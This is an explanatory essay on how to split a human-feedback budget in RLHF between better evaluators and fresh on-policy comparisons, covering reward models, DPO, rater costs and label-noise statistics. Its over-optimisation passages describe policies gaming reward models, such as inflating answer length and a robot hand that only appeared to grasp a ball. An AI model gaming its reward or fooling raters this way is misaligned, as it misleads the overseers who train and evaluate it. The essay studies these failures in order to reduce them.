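# Better evaluators or more on-policy samples: how to spend a limited human feedback budget

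## How human feedback enters training, and the two ways to spend on it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it where no program can check whether an answer is good, as with a summary, a piece of advice or the tone of a reply. The judges, called raters, are mostly paid contractors, and their time is expensive. A laboratory with a fixed budget can either make each judgement more reliable, for instance by hiring better raters or giving them longer, or buy more judgements of the model's current outputs, which after some training may be quite unlike those it produced at the start.

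### The training loop

Much later work follows the version that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. A pretrained model first learns to imitate example answers that people wrote. From then on it helps to think of the model as a *policy*, a rule that gives every possible output some probability for a given prompt. The loop then runs like this:

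1. The developer samples two outputs from the policy for the same prompt.
2. A rater reads both and marks the better one. One such judgement is a *comparison*.
3. The developer fits a *reward model* to the comparisons. This is a language model with a new final layer that gives any output a single score.
4. The policy produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy towards outputs that score well.

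The developer can then return to step 1 with the improved policy.

A count of comparisons can overstate how much feedback was collected. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs. Those pairs all come from one person's reading of one prompt, so they carry much less information than 36 separate judgements. When the team shuffled them into the training data as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data.

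The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of output $y$ on prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the two scores are 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same result, since only the difference matters. Two raters who judged this pair independently would agree about 61% of the time ($0.73^2 + 0.27^2$), so the formula allows for frequent disagreement, even among careful raters. Ouyang and colleagues measured 73% agreement among the raters who labelled their training data.

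Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the raters' choices most probable. The loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the first output and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. A mistaken label on a clear-cut pair therefore has a large effect on the scores.

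Step 4 does not maximise the score alone. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Training maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. For a single output, the penalty is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If $\beta$ is 0.05, an output that has become 100 times more likely loses 0.23 points. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty: it stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model saw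 in training.

Both of these early projects used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that scores the policy's own new outputs and updates the policy in limited steps. A shorter route appeared in 2023. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is 1. Turned around, this expresses the score through the policy:

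$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two outputs' scores, so the rescaling term $Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, cancels. The resulting loss contains only the policy and the labelled pairs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on that loss, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In its original form, DPO is *offline*, meaning that it learns from a fixed set of outputs, whereas PPO is *online* and keeps sampling new ones. A developer can still sample and label new pairs, then run DPO on those.

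### Over-optimisation

A reward model imitates human raters, and the policy is trained to increase the reward model's score. At first, outputs improve as the score rises, but with further training the score keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls. This is *over-optimisation*, a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues observed it with human raters when training models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained several policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty to control how heavily each policy was optimised. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under the heaviest optimisation the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the raters' preferences.

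Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, later measured the curve using a gold evaluator, a large reward model that stood in for the raters. They separate causes that matter for how to spend the budget. One is noise, which on its own slows progress but never reverses it. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of true quality. An output that scores one point above average is then 0.8 points better on average, because selecting for high scores partly selects for errors that raise the score.

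Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to another cause, drift. For example, longer answers may nearly always have been better among the outputs that the raters saw. A reward model fitted to this data scores length highly, so the policy produces longer and longer answers. At some point the extra length stops helping, but the reward model still scores it highly because the data contains no comparisons of answers that long.

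Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that collecting many more of the old comparisons would not, in general, fix this. A reward model of limited capacity cannot match the raters' preferences on every output, so training finds the best approximation on the outputs in the data. The best approximation on the current policy's outputs is usually different, and even with unlimited labels on old outputs, the reward model would converge on the wrong one. They illustrate this with a toy problem in which the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. Its accuracy drops quickly as the policy changes, and the true reward first improves and then worsens. The argument depends on the reward model being unable to represent the raters' preferences exactly. That seems a safe assumption for human taste,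 but the size of the error has to be measured.

Drift is not always harmful, at least over short runs. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), an AI judge scored a small policy's answers to questions that had an answer key. The judge's average score stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, although the answers kept changing. Even there, the improvement in the reward only partly carried over to the policy.

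New human judgements of the current policy's outputs directly address drift. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues derived that splitting training into $k$ rounds, each with a newly fitted reward model, raises the final quality by $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\, d \log k$. Here $d$ is the square root of the total KL divergence, and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is a fitted coefficient for the damage from drift, unrelated to the penalty weight above. Going from one round to two therefore gains as much as going from two to four. The loss from noise does not change. The derivation assumes that every round's reward model is as good as the first, which may well fail if a fixed number of labels must be divided among the rounds.

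Raters also sometimes choose an output that only looks right. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. Experiments with a gold evaluator cannot reproduce this failure, because they treat its labels as correct by definition. If raters share a blind spot, more or newer labels from them will repeat it, and only a better evaluator helps.

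### What "a better evaluator" can mean

An evaluator is whatever judges the outputs: a rater alone, a rater with assistance, a reward model, or an AI judge (a language model that compares outputs in a person's place). A laboratory can improve evaluation in several quite different ways:

- It can hire more skilled raters. Ouyang and colleagues chose their team of about 40 contractors with a screening test.
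- It can pay for more time, on each comparison or on training and supervision. Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback.
- It can collect several votes on the same pair, which multiplies the price of that pair.
- It can give raters AI assistance, such as a model that points out errors. Stiennon and colleagues already suggested training systems to help people evaluate outputs that are hard to judge unaided.
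- It can use a larger or better trained reward model on the same comparisons.

The last of these options takes computing power but no rater time. It can be worthwhile. In the summarisation work, doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8%, compared with about 1.1% for doubling the number of comparisons. The other options all use some of the human feedback budget, so they compete with buying more labels.

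### Two things that go by the name of "more on-policy samples"

An *on-policy sample* is an output drawn from the current policy. Researchers use the term more loosely for preference data than in the rest of reinforcement learning. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert notes that it often includes outputs from the current family of models. He adds that the need for such data "is not well documented", though several laboratories' reports of repeated training rounds are consistent with such a need.

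Either the existing reward model or human raters can judge samples from the current policy. In step 4 of the loop, the reward model judges them, which takes compute but no human time. InstructGPT's PPO stage ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and most of the comparisons used to train its reward model were of outputs from earlier, supervised policies. A *fresh comparison* is a new human judgement of on-policy samples. It takes rater time as well as compute, and the laboratory must then update its reward model or its policy on the new labels.

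Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) note in *D2PO* that standard methods such as PPO train on new outputs from the policy but do not collect new preferences as they go. They compared methods on a toy task in which an output earns a point for each target word it contains. Every method had 5,600 "gold" labels from the true scoring rule. One baseline used them all on outputs from the initial policy, then used the resulting reward model to label 64,000 newer pairs. Another used 1,600 at the start and kept 4,000 for outputs that the policy produced as it learned. Both trained on on-policy samples, but only the second collected new gold labels for them.

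Only fresh human comparisons compete directly with better evaluation for the human feedback budget. Much of the published evidence for on-policy training concerns sampling that needs no new human labels. For example, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two algorithms on identical preference data, which tests how best to use labels already paid for. A win for PPO in such a test is a reason to use compute for sampling, but it is weak evidence about how to spend the next dollar of rater time.

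The two options interact. Training on scores from the existing reward model changes the policy, and the further the policy moves, the less the old comparisons cover its current outputs. Heavy use of these scores can therefore make new human labels more valuable. Some recent methods deliberately combine the two. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) trains an ensemble of reward models and requests a human label only for prompts where the models disagree about the best output. The ensemble labels the rest. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model and the policy together as new human choices arrive.

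Early work on summarisation already involved a choice between fresh labels and reliable ones. In the summarisation experiments of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters preferred a policy trained with continuing data collection 71% of the time over one whose labels all covered samples from the original model. On simpler stylistic tasks, the two did about equally well. But the summarisation raters turned out to be rewarding something other than what the researchers wanted. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues worked on the same problem but collected labels in large batches instead of continuously and worked closely with raters, in part trading freshness for reliability. Their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. They also used much larger models, so it is unclear which change made their summaries better.

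### Marginal return

The *marginal return* on a kind of spending is the gain in policy quality from one more dollar, or one more rater hour, spent that way. If $Q(E,F)$ is the quality of the final policy when the laboratory spends $E$ on better evaluation and $F$ on fresh comparisons, the two marginal returns are $\partial Q/\partial E$ and $\partial Q/\partial F$. As long as one is higher, moving money towards it improves the policy. Average returns can mislead, since fresh comparisons might account for most of the progress so far and still have the lower marginal return today.

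$Q$ has to come from a judge outside the training loop, because over-optimisation raises the reward model's score without raising quality. Even *reward model accuracy*, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the reference labels, is only an indirect measure of quality. Lambert calls it "a proxy for a proxy" in *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with his textbook.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind brings steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. When labels are the limiting factor, adding 1,000 comparisons to an existing 1,000 produces nearly ninety times as much gain as adding them to 100,000. But their experiments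 only compared outputs from one fixed policy, and returns could fall more slowly if the comparisons used new outputs from the policy as it is updated.

The ranking of the options can also depend on whether the budget is measured in dollars or rater hours. A specialist may cost several times as much per hour as a generalist but take no longer to make a comparison, while AI assistance costs money to run but may save rater hours. A laboratory that cannot find more qualified raters at any price should measure its budget in hours.

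## What human comparisons cost

A comparison costs the rater's time multiplied by their hourly rate, plus overheads. The time varies widely. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people rated chatbot conversations for helpfulness or harmlessness and took just under a minute per item. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took about seven minutes to choose between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared finished pieces of professional work, such as slide decks and spreadsheets, and an expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average.

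Asking annotators for more than a choice can add a little time or a lot. The annotators with the long answers also marked the passages they liked and disliked, which took only 9% more time, probably because they had already spent most of the seven minutes reading carefully. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, explaining a quick rating aloud afterwards took about five times as long as giving it.

### General raters

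The lowest price, 8.3 cents a label, comes from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026). Crowdworkers on Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, labeled 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech at £9 an hour plus the platform's fee. The wages covered 26 hours, or 19 seconds per label, so this was much lighter work than comparing two answers. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) paid Prolific crowdworkers 41 cents a label and linguistics students 69 cents to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, one specific person or nobody in particular.

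Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, estimate that an actual comparison costs $0.10 to $0.70 per pair and takes between 10 seconds and five minutes. Their raters could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final judgement themselves. If the highest price goes with the longest time, the pay is about $8.40 an hour, less than Prolific workers received in either of the studies above.

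Studies of training budgets often take their prices from older work. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, assume $0.50 to $1.00 per human example. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, trace that range to a 2021 estimate by Kiela and colleagues for supervised training examples, not comparisons. They also cite a 2024 price of $0.67 per comparison through Google Cloud's labelling service.

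In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) use a cost of $1.30 per comparison. They divided the "at least $60K" that Ganguli and colleagues paid crowdworkers for a 2022 dataset by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples, and took the low end of the result. Those crowdworkers were trying to provoke harmful replies from a chatbot, so the figure is for a different job. Banerjee and colleagues present it as what the labour for a similar collection might cost today.

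### Specialist raters

The public evidence on what specialists cost is mostly advertised hourly rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, lists up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Medicine is harder to price because AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's tally from December 2026, groups it with law and finance, for which platforms advertise rates from $24 to $300.

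The top rates are probably not typical. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 a day per contractor, which is what 20 minutes of work would earn at the top attorney rate. Most contractors must therefore either earn far less per hour or work very little. The advertised jobs also include tasks other than comparing outputs.

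Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a specialist's review costs $86, based on the measured time and median US wages of about $47 an hour. They note that experts as experienced as theirs probably cost more. At $120 an hour the same review would cost $218, and at $400 an hour it would cost $727. Later comparisons on the same task should go faster because the specialist already knows the request and its reference files.

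### AI judges

An AI judge costs about a cent or less per comparison. Banerjee and colleagues report 1.0 cents per pair for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summaries, at commercial prices for running the models. Nearly all of that pays for 32 votes on each pair, so a single vote costs well under a tenth of a cent. Raghavendra and colleagues spent 0.11 cents per comparison with GPT-4o in early 2025. The table lists the cost per judgement for people and AI judges.

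| Source | Year of figure | Task | Who judged | Dollars per judgement | Minutes per judgement | Paid or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | 2026 | Hate-speech label, one comment | Crowdworkers | 0.083 | 0.3 | Paid, with platform fee |
| Liu and colleagues | 2025 | Comparison | Raters with search and AI tools | 0.10 to 0.70 | 0.2 to 5 | Estimated |
| Hartmann | 2026 | Pronoun label, one comment | Crowdworkers | 0.41 | 0.6 to 1.2 | Paid |
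| Hartmann | 2026 | Pronoun label, one comment | Linguistics students | 0.69 | 0.6 to 1.2 | Paid |
| Kiela and colleagues, cited by Raghavendra and colleagues | 2021 | Supervised training example | General annotators | 0.50 to 1.00 | – | Estimated |
| Lee and colleagues, cited by Raghavendra and colleagues | 2024 | Comparison | Google Cloud's labelling service | 0.67 | – | Reported as paid |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 2022 data | Provoking a chatbot, used as a stand-in for a comparison | Crowdworkers | 1.30 | – | Estimated, labour only |
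| *PERSONAJUDGE* | 2026 | Helpfulness or harmlessness rating | Study participants | – | 0.9 | Time measured |
| *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | 2025 | Comparison of long answers | Annotators | – | 7 | Time measured |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 2025 | Comparison of professional work | Specialists | 86 | 109 | Time measured, price estimated |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | 2025 | Comparison | AI judge, GPT-4o | 0.0011 | – | Paid |
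| Banerjee and colleagues | 2026 | Comparison, 32 votes | AI judge, Qwen-3-32B | 0.010 to 0.019 | – | Estimated from list prices |

The most expensive human judgement in the table costs about 1,000 times as much as the cheapest, mostly because it takes longer. The specialists took around 350 times as long as the hate-speech raters, while their assumed hourly wage was about four times as high. A laboratory estimating its own cost per judgement should therefore first find out how long its outputs take to read.

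### Cost per correct label

Evaluators who charge less per label can cost more per correct label if they are less accurate. Suppose one group charges $0.50 per comparison and picks the better output 60% of the time, while another charges $0.70 and is right 90% of the time. Dividing price by accuracy gives $0.83 per correct label for the first group and $0.78 for the second. The more expensive group costs less per correct label whenever its accuracy is higher by a larger factor than its price.

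In Hartmann's study, the students' higher accuracy did not make up for their higher price. The seven students were right 80.8% of the time, and the 41 crowdworkers who claimed relevant expertise were right 68.5% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant in such a small sample. One hundred correct labels cost $85.13 from the students and $59.82 from the crowdworkers. Even if the students had never made a mistake, their labels would have cost $68.75 per hundred. However, the crowdworkers' price seems to cover only wages, and adding a platform fee of one third, as in the hate-speech study, would raise it to about $80.

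The order reverses when only usable labels are counted. Hartmann set aside 23 of the 41 crowdworkers for poor attention or accuracy but still had to pay them, so 100 usable labels cost $93.33, against $68.75 for the students. But this comparison understates the students' cost. The same selection kept only two of the seven students, and spreading the whole group's pay over those two would give about $241 per 100 labels. The case shows how much discarded work can add to the price of labels, but it is weak evidence that careful recruitment pays for itself.

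Extra votes were an expensive way to gain accuracy here. A majority vote among all 48 people was right 86.2% of the time, but that took roughly 13 votes per comment, at a cost of about $6. Hartmann did not look for the smallest number of votes that would have been as accurate.

Cost per correct label is a crude measure when there are only two options, because it ignores the effect of wrong labels. By this measure, a coin toss beats every human rater, since it is right half the time and costs nothing. But the laboratory does not know which labels are wrong, so it trains on all of them, and the wrong ones cancel out some of the right ones. Statistical theory gives a better measure, based on how much information each label carries.

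Preference tasks also often lack an answer key. Hartmann could score labels against reference answers, but the specialists in *GDPval* agreed with one another only 71% of the time. For work like theirs, a label can be correct only in the sense that it agrees with a chosen judge.

### Human judgement against compute

Training on a label costs very little next to these prices. Wang and colleagues calculated the compute cost per example from their own running times and current rental prices. It ranged from $0.00002 for supervised training of a one-billion-parameter model to $0.0003 for DPO on an eight-billion-parameter model. A 67-cent comparison costs more than 2,000 times as much as the DPO compute used to train on it.

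Sampling the outputs is also cheap. Banerjee and colleagues spent $15.56 generating the conversations behind more than 100,000 helpfulness pairs, or between 0.01 and 0.02 cents per pair. Longer outputs cost more to produce, but they also take longer to judge. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional's work on one of their tasks costs $361 on average and that GPT-5 does it for about 1/474 of that. Two attempts by the model would then cost about $1.50, and a specialist's review of them would cost $86.

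Replacing old outputs with on-policy samples therefore adds almost nothing to the price of each comparison. Compute can still matter when a laboratory trains on many machine-scored outputs for every human label. At $0.0003 each, 1,000 outputs cost $0.30, about the price of a cheap human comparison. The measurements come from small models and an economical form of fine-tuning, so they are a poor guide to what a frontier model would cost.

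### What a new round of collection adds

Fresh comparisons have costs, such as recruiting, that hardly depend on the number of labels, and some of these costs recur with every round. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years of professional experience, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. The hate-speech study needed less preparation, but its test and pilot sessions still accounted for 31% of the wages.

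Checking the labels takes additional time. In *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for searching through text and images, annotators spent ten minutes on each question and validators spent another four. The task was not a comparison, but allowing 40% more time for checking is plausible for comparisons too.

Human comparisons also take time to collect. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly batches, and puts a smaller contract at about $500,000. The early batches serve partly to calibrate the instructions, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of them than of later ones. Vendors book raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, so a laboratory that falls behind schedule often cannot postpone the work. It may have to keep paying for comparisons of outputs from a model it no longer trusts. This makes it hard to combine specialist judgement with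 frequent rounds of collection.

Small teams also take a long time to collect labels. Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. At that pace, 10,000 comparisons take three to five weeks. If the policy keeps training in the meantime, the first labels may be for outputs it no longer produces.

Each round also ends with retraining and testing. Going by the figures above, this takes little compute, but it may take considerable engineering time, which Wang and colleagues leave out of their costs.

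If, for example, each round cost $5,000 to set up and each comparison cost $1.40, a $50,000 budget would buy about 32,000 comparisons in a single round but only about 21,000 spread over four. In Gao and colleagues' derivation, each doubling of the number of rounds brings the same gain, but it adds twice as much in set-up costs as the previous doubling. Adding rounds therefore stops being worth the money at some point, and that happens sooner when set-up costs are high.

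### Which figures to budget from

Raghavendra and colleagues point out that the leading laboratories usually do not disclose what they pay for human labels, and several of the public figures are poor substitutes. The $0.50 to $1.00 range is five years old and was not a price for comparisons. The $1.30 estimate is based on 2022 wages for a different task. Both are adequate for a rough comparison with AI judges, where prices differ by a factor of 25 or more, but not for choosing between two groups of raters whose prices differ by half. The range from Liu and colleagues is for comparisons, but it is an estimate, and its upper end is seven times its lower end. The $86 for a specialist's review is best read as a lower bound for a first review of that length.

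AI-judge prices go out of date even faster. The price page that Banerjee and colleagues used in July 2026 no longer lists their models. Hartmann declines to give a dollar figure for AI labels, arguing that AI companies currently sell their services at a loss.

It is safer to build a price from its parts:

$$\text{price per usable comparison} = \frac{\text{hourly rate} \times \text{hours per comparison} \times (1 + \text{fee})}{\text{share of comparisons kept}}$$

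At the £9 hourly Prolific wage (about $12), the seven-minute comparison of long answers costs $1.40 in rater time. A platform fee of one third raises that to $1.87. If the laboratory then discards a fifth of the work, each usable comparison costs $2.33, well above every general-rater price in the table. The same seven minutes from a software engineer at $120 an hour cost $14 before any fee or discards. The time and the share kept depend heavily on the task, and a laboratory can measure both in a small pilot before it signs a contract.

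## What statistical theory predicts about better labels and more labels

An *effective comparison* is the amount of information in one noise-free label. A laboratory needs this unit to measure how much the reward model learns from each comparison, which the price per usable comparison does not show.

### What a wrong label costs

Suppose the laboratory wants to learn the preferences of a reference judge, who would choose the first of two outputs with probability $p$. A rater makes the same choice as the judge, except that with probability $\eta$ the label comes out flipped. The rater's reliability is then $1-\eta$, and the rater picks the first output with probability

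$$q = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,p$$

When $p$ changes, $q$ changes by only $(1-2\eta)$ times as much. If the pair is close to even, the random scatter in the labels is about the same with or without the flips. The number of labels it takes to detect a signal grows with the inverse square of the signal's size, so $n$ noisy labels are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,(1-2\eta)^2$$

noise-free ones. At 70% reliability, 30 wrong labels in every 100 cancel out 30 right ones, which leaves a net 40. The signal has 0.4 of its full strength, and 0.4 squared is 0.16, so the 100 labels are worth 16 effective comparisons.

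| Reliability | Effective comparisons per 100 labels | Price increase that ten more points would justify |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | up to 4 times |
| 70% | 16 | up to 2.25 times |
| 80% | 36 | up to 1.78 times |
| 90% | 64 | up to 1.56 times |
| 100% | 100 | – |

Raising reliability from 70% to 80% is therefore worth as much as buying 2.25 times as many labels, so it pays if the new price per label is less than 2.25 times the original price. A ten-point gain is worth more when the raters are less accurate. In the earlier example, one group charged $0.50 per label at 60% accuracy and the other charged $0.70 at 90%. Their costs per correct label were nearly equal, but the first group costs $12.50 per effective comparison and the second costs $1.09. Random labels would have the lowest cost per correct label even though they provide no information.

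Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for training a policy. They correct the DPO loss for the flips by taking $(1-\eta)$ times the loss on the label as given, subtracting $\eta$ times the loss on the opposite label, and dividing by $1-2\eta$. On average this equals the loss on clean labels. Reaching a given quality then takes roughly $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many labels as it would without noise. The proof assumes that flips are random and occur at a rate the developer knows. The error in the learned policy shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so 2.25 times as many labels removes a third of it.

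Noise does more damage on clear-cut pairs than the formula implies, because clean labels on those pairs would vary very little. If the judge would choose the first output 95% of the time, 100 labels at 80% reliability are worth about 10 clean ones, and 100 labels at 70% are worth between three and four. Raising reliability from 70% to 80% is then worth as much as collecting nearly 2.8 times as many labels.

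A laboratory can estimate the loss from rater error without an answer key by having two raters judge the same pairs. If every pair has a definite right answer and the raters err independently, their agreement rate $A$ satisfies $(1-2\eta)^2 = 2A-1$. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters would mean that each label provides 0.46 effective comparisons and that raters are right about 84% of the time. For the specialists in *GDPval*, who agreed 71% of the time, each label would provide 0.42 effective comparisons.

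### A second vote or a new pair

Majority voting is a common way to make labels more reliable. With three votes that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right with probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$. The majority label is then worth $(2 \times 0.784 - 1)^2$, or 0.32 effective comparisons. The same three votes on three separate pairs are worth $3 \times 0.16 = 0.48$, so majority voting loses a third of the information. Part of the loss comes from treating a 2–1 vote like a 3–0 vote. Recording the split and weighting each label accordingly raises the value to 0.37, which is still less than 0.48.

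In this model, the majority of three votes on one pair never provides more information than one vote on each of three new pairs, however reliable the raters are. It comes closest when the raters are barely better than chance, where it provides three quarters as much information. With near-perfect raters, it provides about one third as much, because the second and third votes add almost nothing. The calculation ignores the small cost of sampling new outputs.

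Experiments on classification tasks, none of which used preference pairs, point the same way. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) compared two ways to spend 12,000 labels: labelling 12,000 items once or 4,000 items three times. Labelling more items once scored higher on every task and with every model, although the margins were small: 81.5 against 80.4 on average for detecting offensive language, and 58.7 against 56.9 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also tried labelling 10,000 items once and spending the remaining 2,000 labels on the 1,000 items that the trained model fitted worst. This scored 81.6 and 59.1, slightly better than labelling 12,000 items once.

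According to an older argument, repeated votes help when raters are poor, and this can be true if the training method is naive. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) studied image classification with simulated workers who either always answered correctly or guessed at random. With a standard method for estimating worker reliability, collecting up to five votes per image improved the result, because the method could learn about workers only from their disagreements with one another. The paper's own method compares each worker's answers with the predictions of the model being trained. With that method, one vote per image was best, even when only a fifth of the workers were reliable. The theory guarantees this only for workers who are right at least 82.5% of the time, but single votes also did better in experiments where accuracy was well below that,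 including one with real annotations.

Repeated votes are still useful for measuring how often raters disagree and for making a small test set more trustworthy. For laboratories that want majority labels, *Minority Reports* (2025) describes a rule for stopping voting early that cut annotation costs by 35% while keeping more than 99.9% of those labels unchanged.

### Errors that raters share

The formula assumes that errors are independent. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes a similar assumption in the Bradley-Terry model. Each rater sees the true value of an output plus a personal bias, and the difference between the biases on the two outputs is an independent random draw. This assumption fails when raters all fall for the same confident but false answer.

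Suppose that on one pair in five, every rater prefers the worse output, and that on the rest, each rater is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall. But the majority of three votes is right only 76.6% of the time instead of 78.4%, and adding more votes can't raise that above 80%. Labels on new pairs would contain the same shared error.

Agreement between raters would also hide the problem. Two of these raters agree on 82.5% of pairs, which implies a reliability of about 90% under the independence assumption. A laboratory relying on agreement alone would conclude that each label provided 0.65 effective comparisons, four times what the formula gives for the true reliability of 70%. Even the lower figure overstates what can be learned from the labels about the misleading pairs. Detecting the problem requires a judge who does not share the blind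 spot, such as a specialist with time to check the facts.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training on fresh comparisons. It assumes an exact judge and notes that otherwise the policy converges to the judge's preferences. With an inexact judge, faster learning therefore brings the policy to the wrong target sooner.

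### Pairs that are hard to judge

The formula also treats every pair as equally noisy, but raters are less consistent on close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers and later judged some of the same pairs again. They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". There were only 75 repeated judgements in total, so the gap could be due to chance, though it is in the expected direction. Applying the agreement formula to these figures gives 0.48 and 0.17 effective comparisons per label, so a "slightly better" label would be worth about a third as much as a "much better" one.

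An average flip rate can therefore be misleading. If half the labels are coin tosses and the other half are 90% reliable, average reliability is 70%, and the formula gives 16 effective comparisons per 100 labels. A developer who knows which half is which can discard the coin tosses and get 32 from the remaining 50. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a training loss that estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, in an attempt to get some of this benefit without knowing in advance which pairs are noisy.

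This matters for fresh comparisons because a trained policy's outputs may well be closer to each other in quality than its predecessor's were. If reliability falls from 75% on old pairs to 65% on new ones, each label provides 0.09 effective comparisons instead of 0.25. Each effective comparison on the new outputs would then have to be 2.8 times as useful as one on the old outputs for a new label to match an old one.

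### Tests with noise added on purpose

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how label noise affects the trained policy. They used a large reward model as the gold evaluator, corrupted its labels at rates from 5% to 50%, and trained a smaller model on them with DPO. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. Below 30% noise, a ten-point increase in noise lowered the trained policy's win rate against the untrained policy by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points.

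The effective-comparisons formula predicts a curve of this shape. Going from 10% to 20% noise divides the number of effective comparisons by 1.8, which hardly matters when labels are plentiful and returns are diminishing. Going from 40% to 45% divides it by four, and at 50% it falls to zero. Policies trained at 45% noise still beat the untrained one, which is consistent with the formula. At that noise level, hundreds of thousands of pairs would still be worth 1% as many clean comparisons, or several thousand.

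Real labels fall where the curve starts to steepen. Gao, Alon and Metzler cite error rates of 19% to 37% for crowdworkers on one set of chatbot questions. Under the formula, a label at 19% is worth almost six times as much as one at 37%. A laboratory therefore has a strong reason to improve its raters before buying more of their labels if their error rate is near 37%, but much less to gain from improving them if it is near 19%.

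The experiment compared three kinds of noise: labels flipped at random, extra noise on close pairs, and random errors added to the gold evaluator's scores. At equal rates, all three did similar damage, which suggests that uneven noise across pairs is not a serious problem for the formula in practice. The experiment did not test systematic errors that raters share, which are more worrying.

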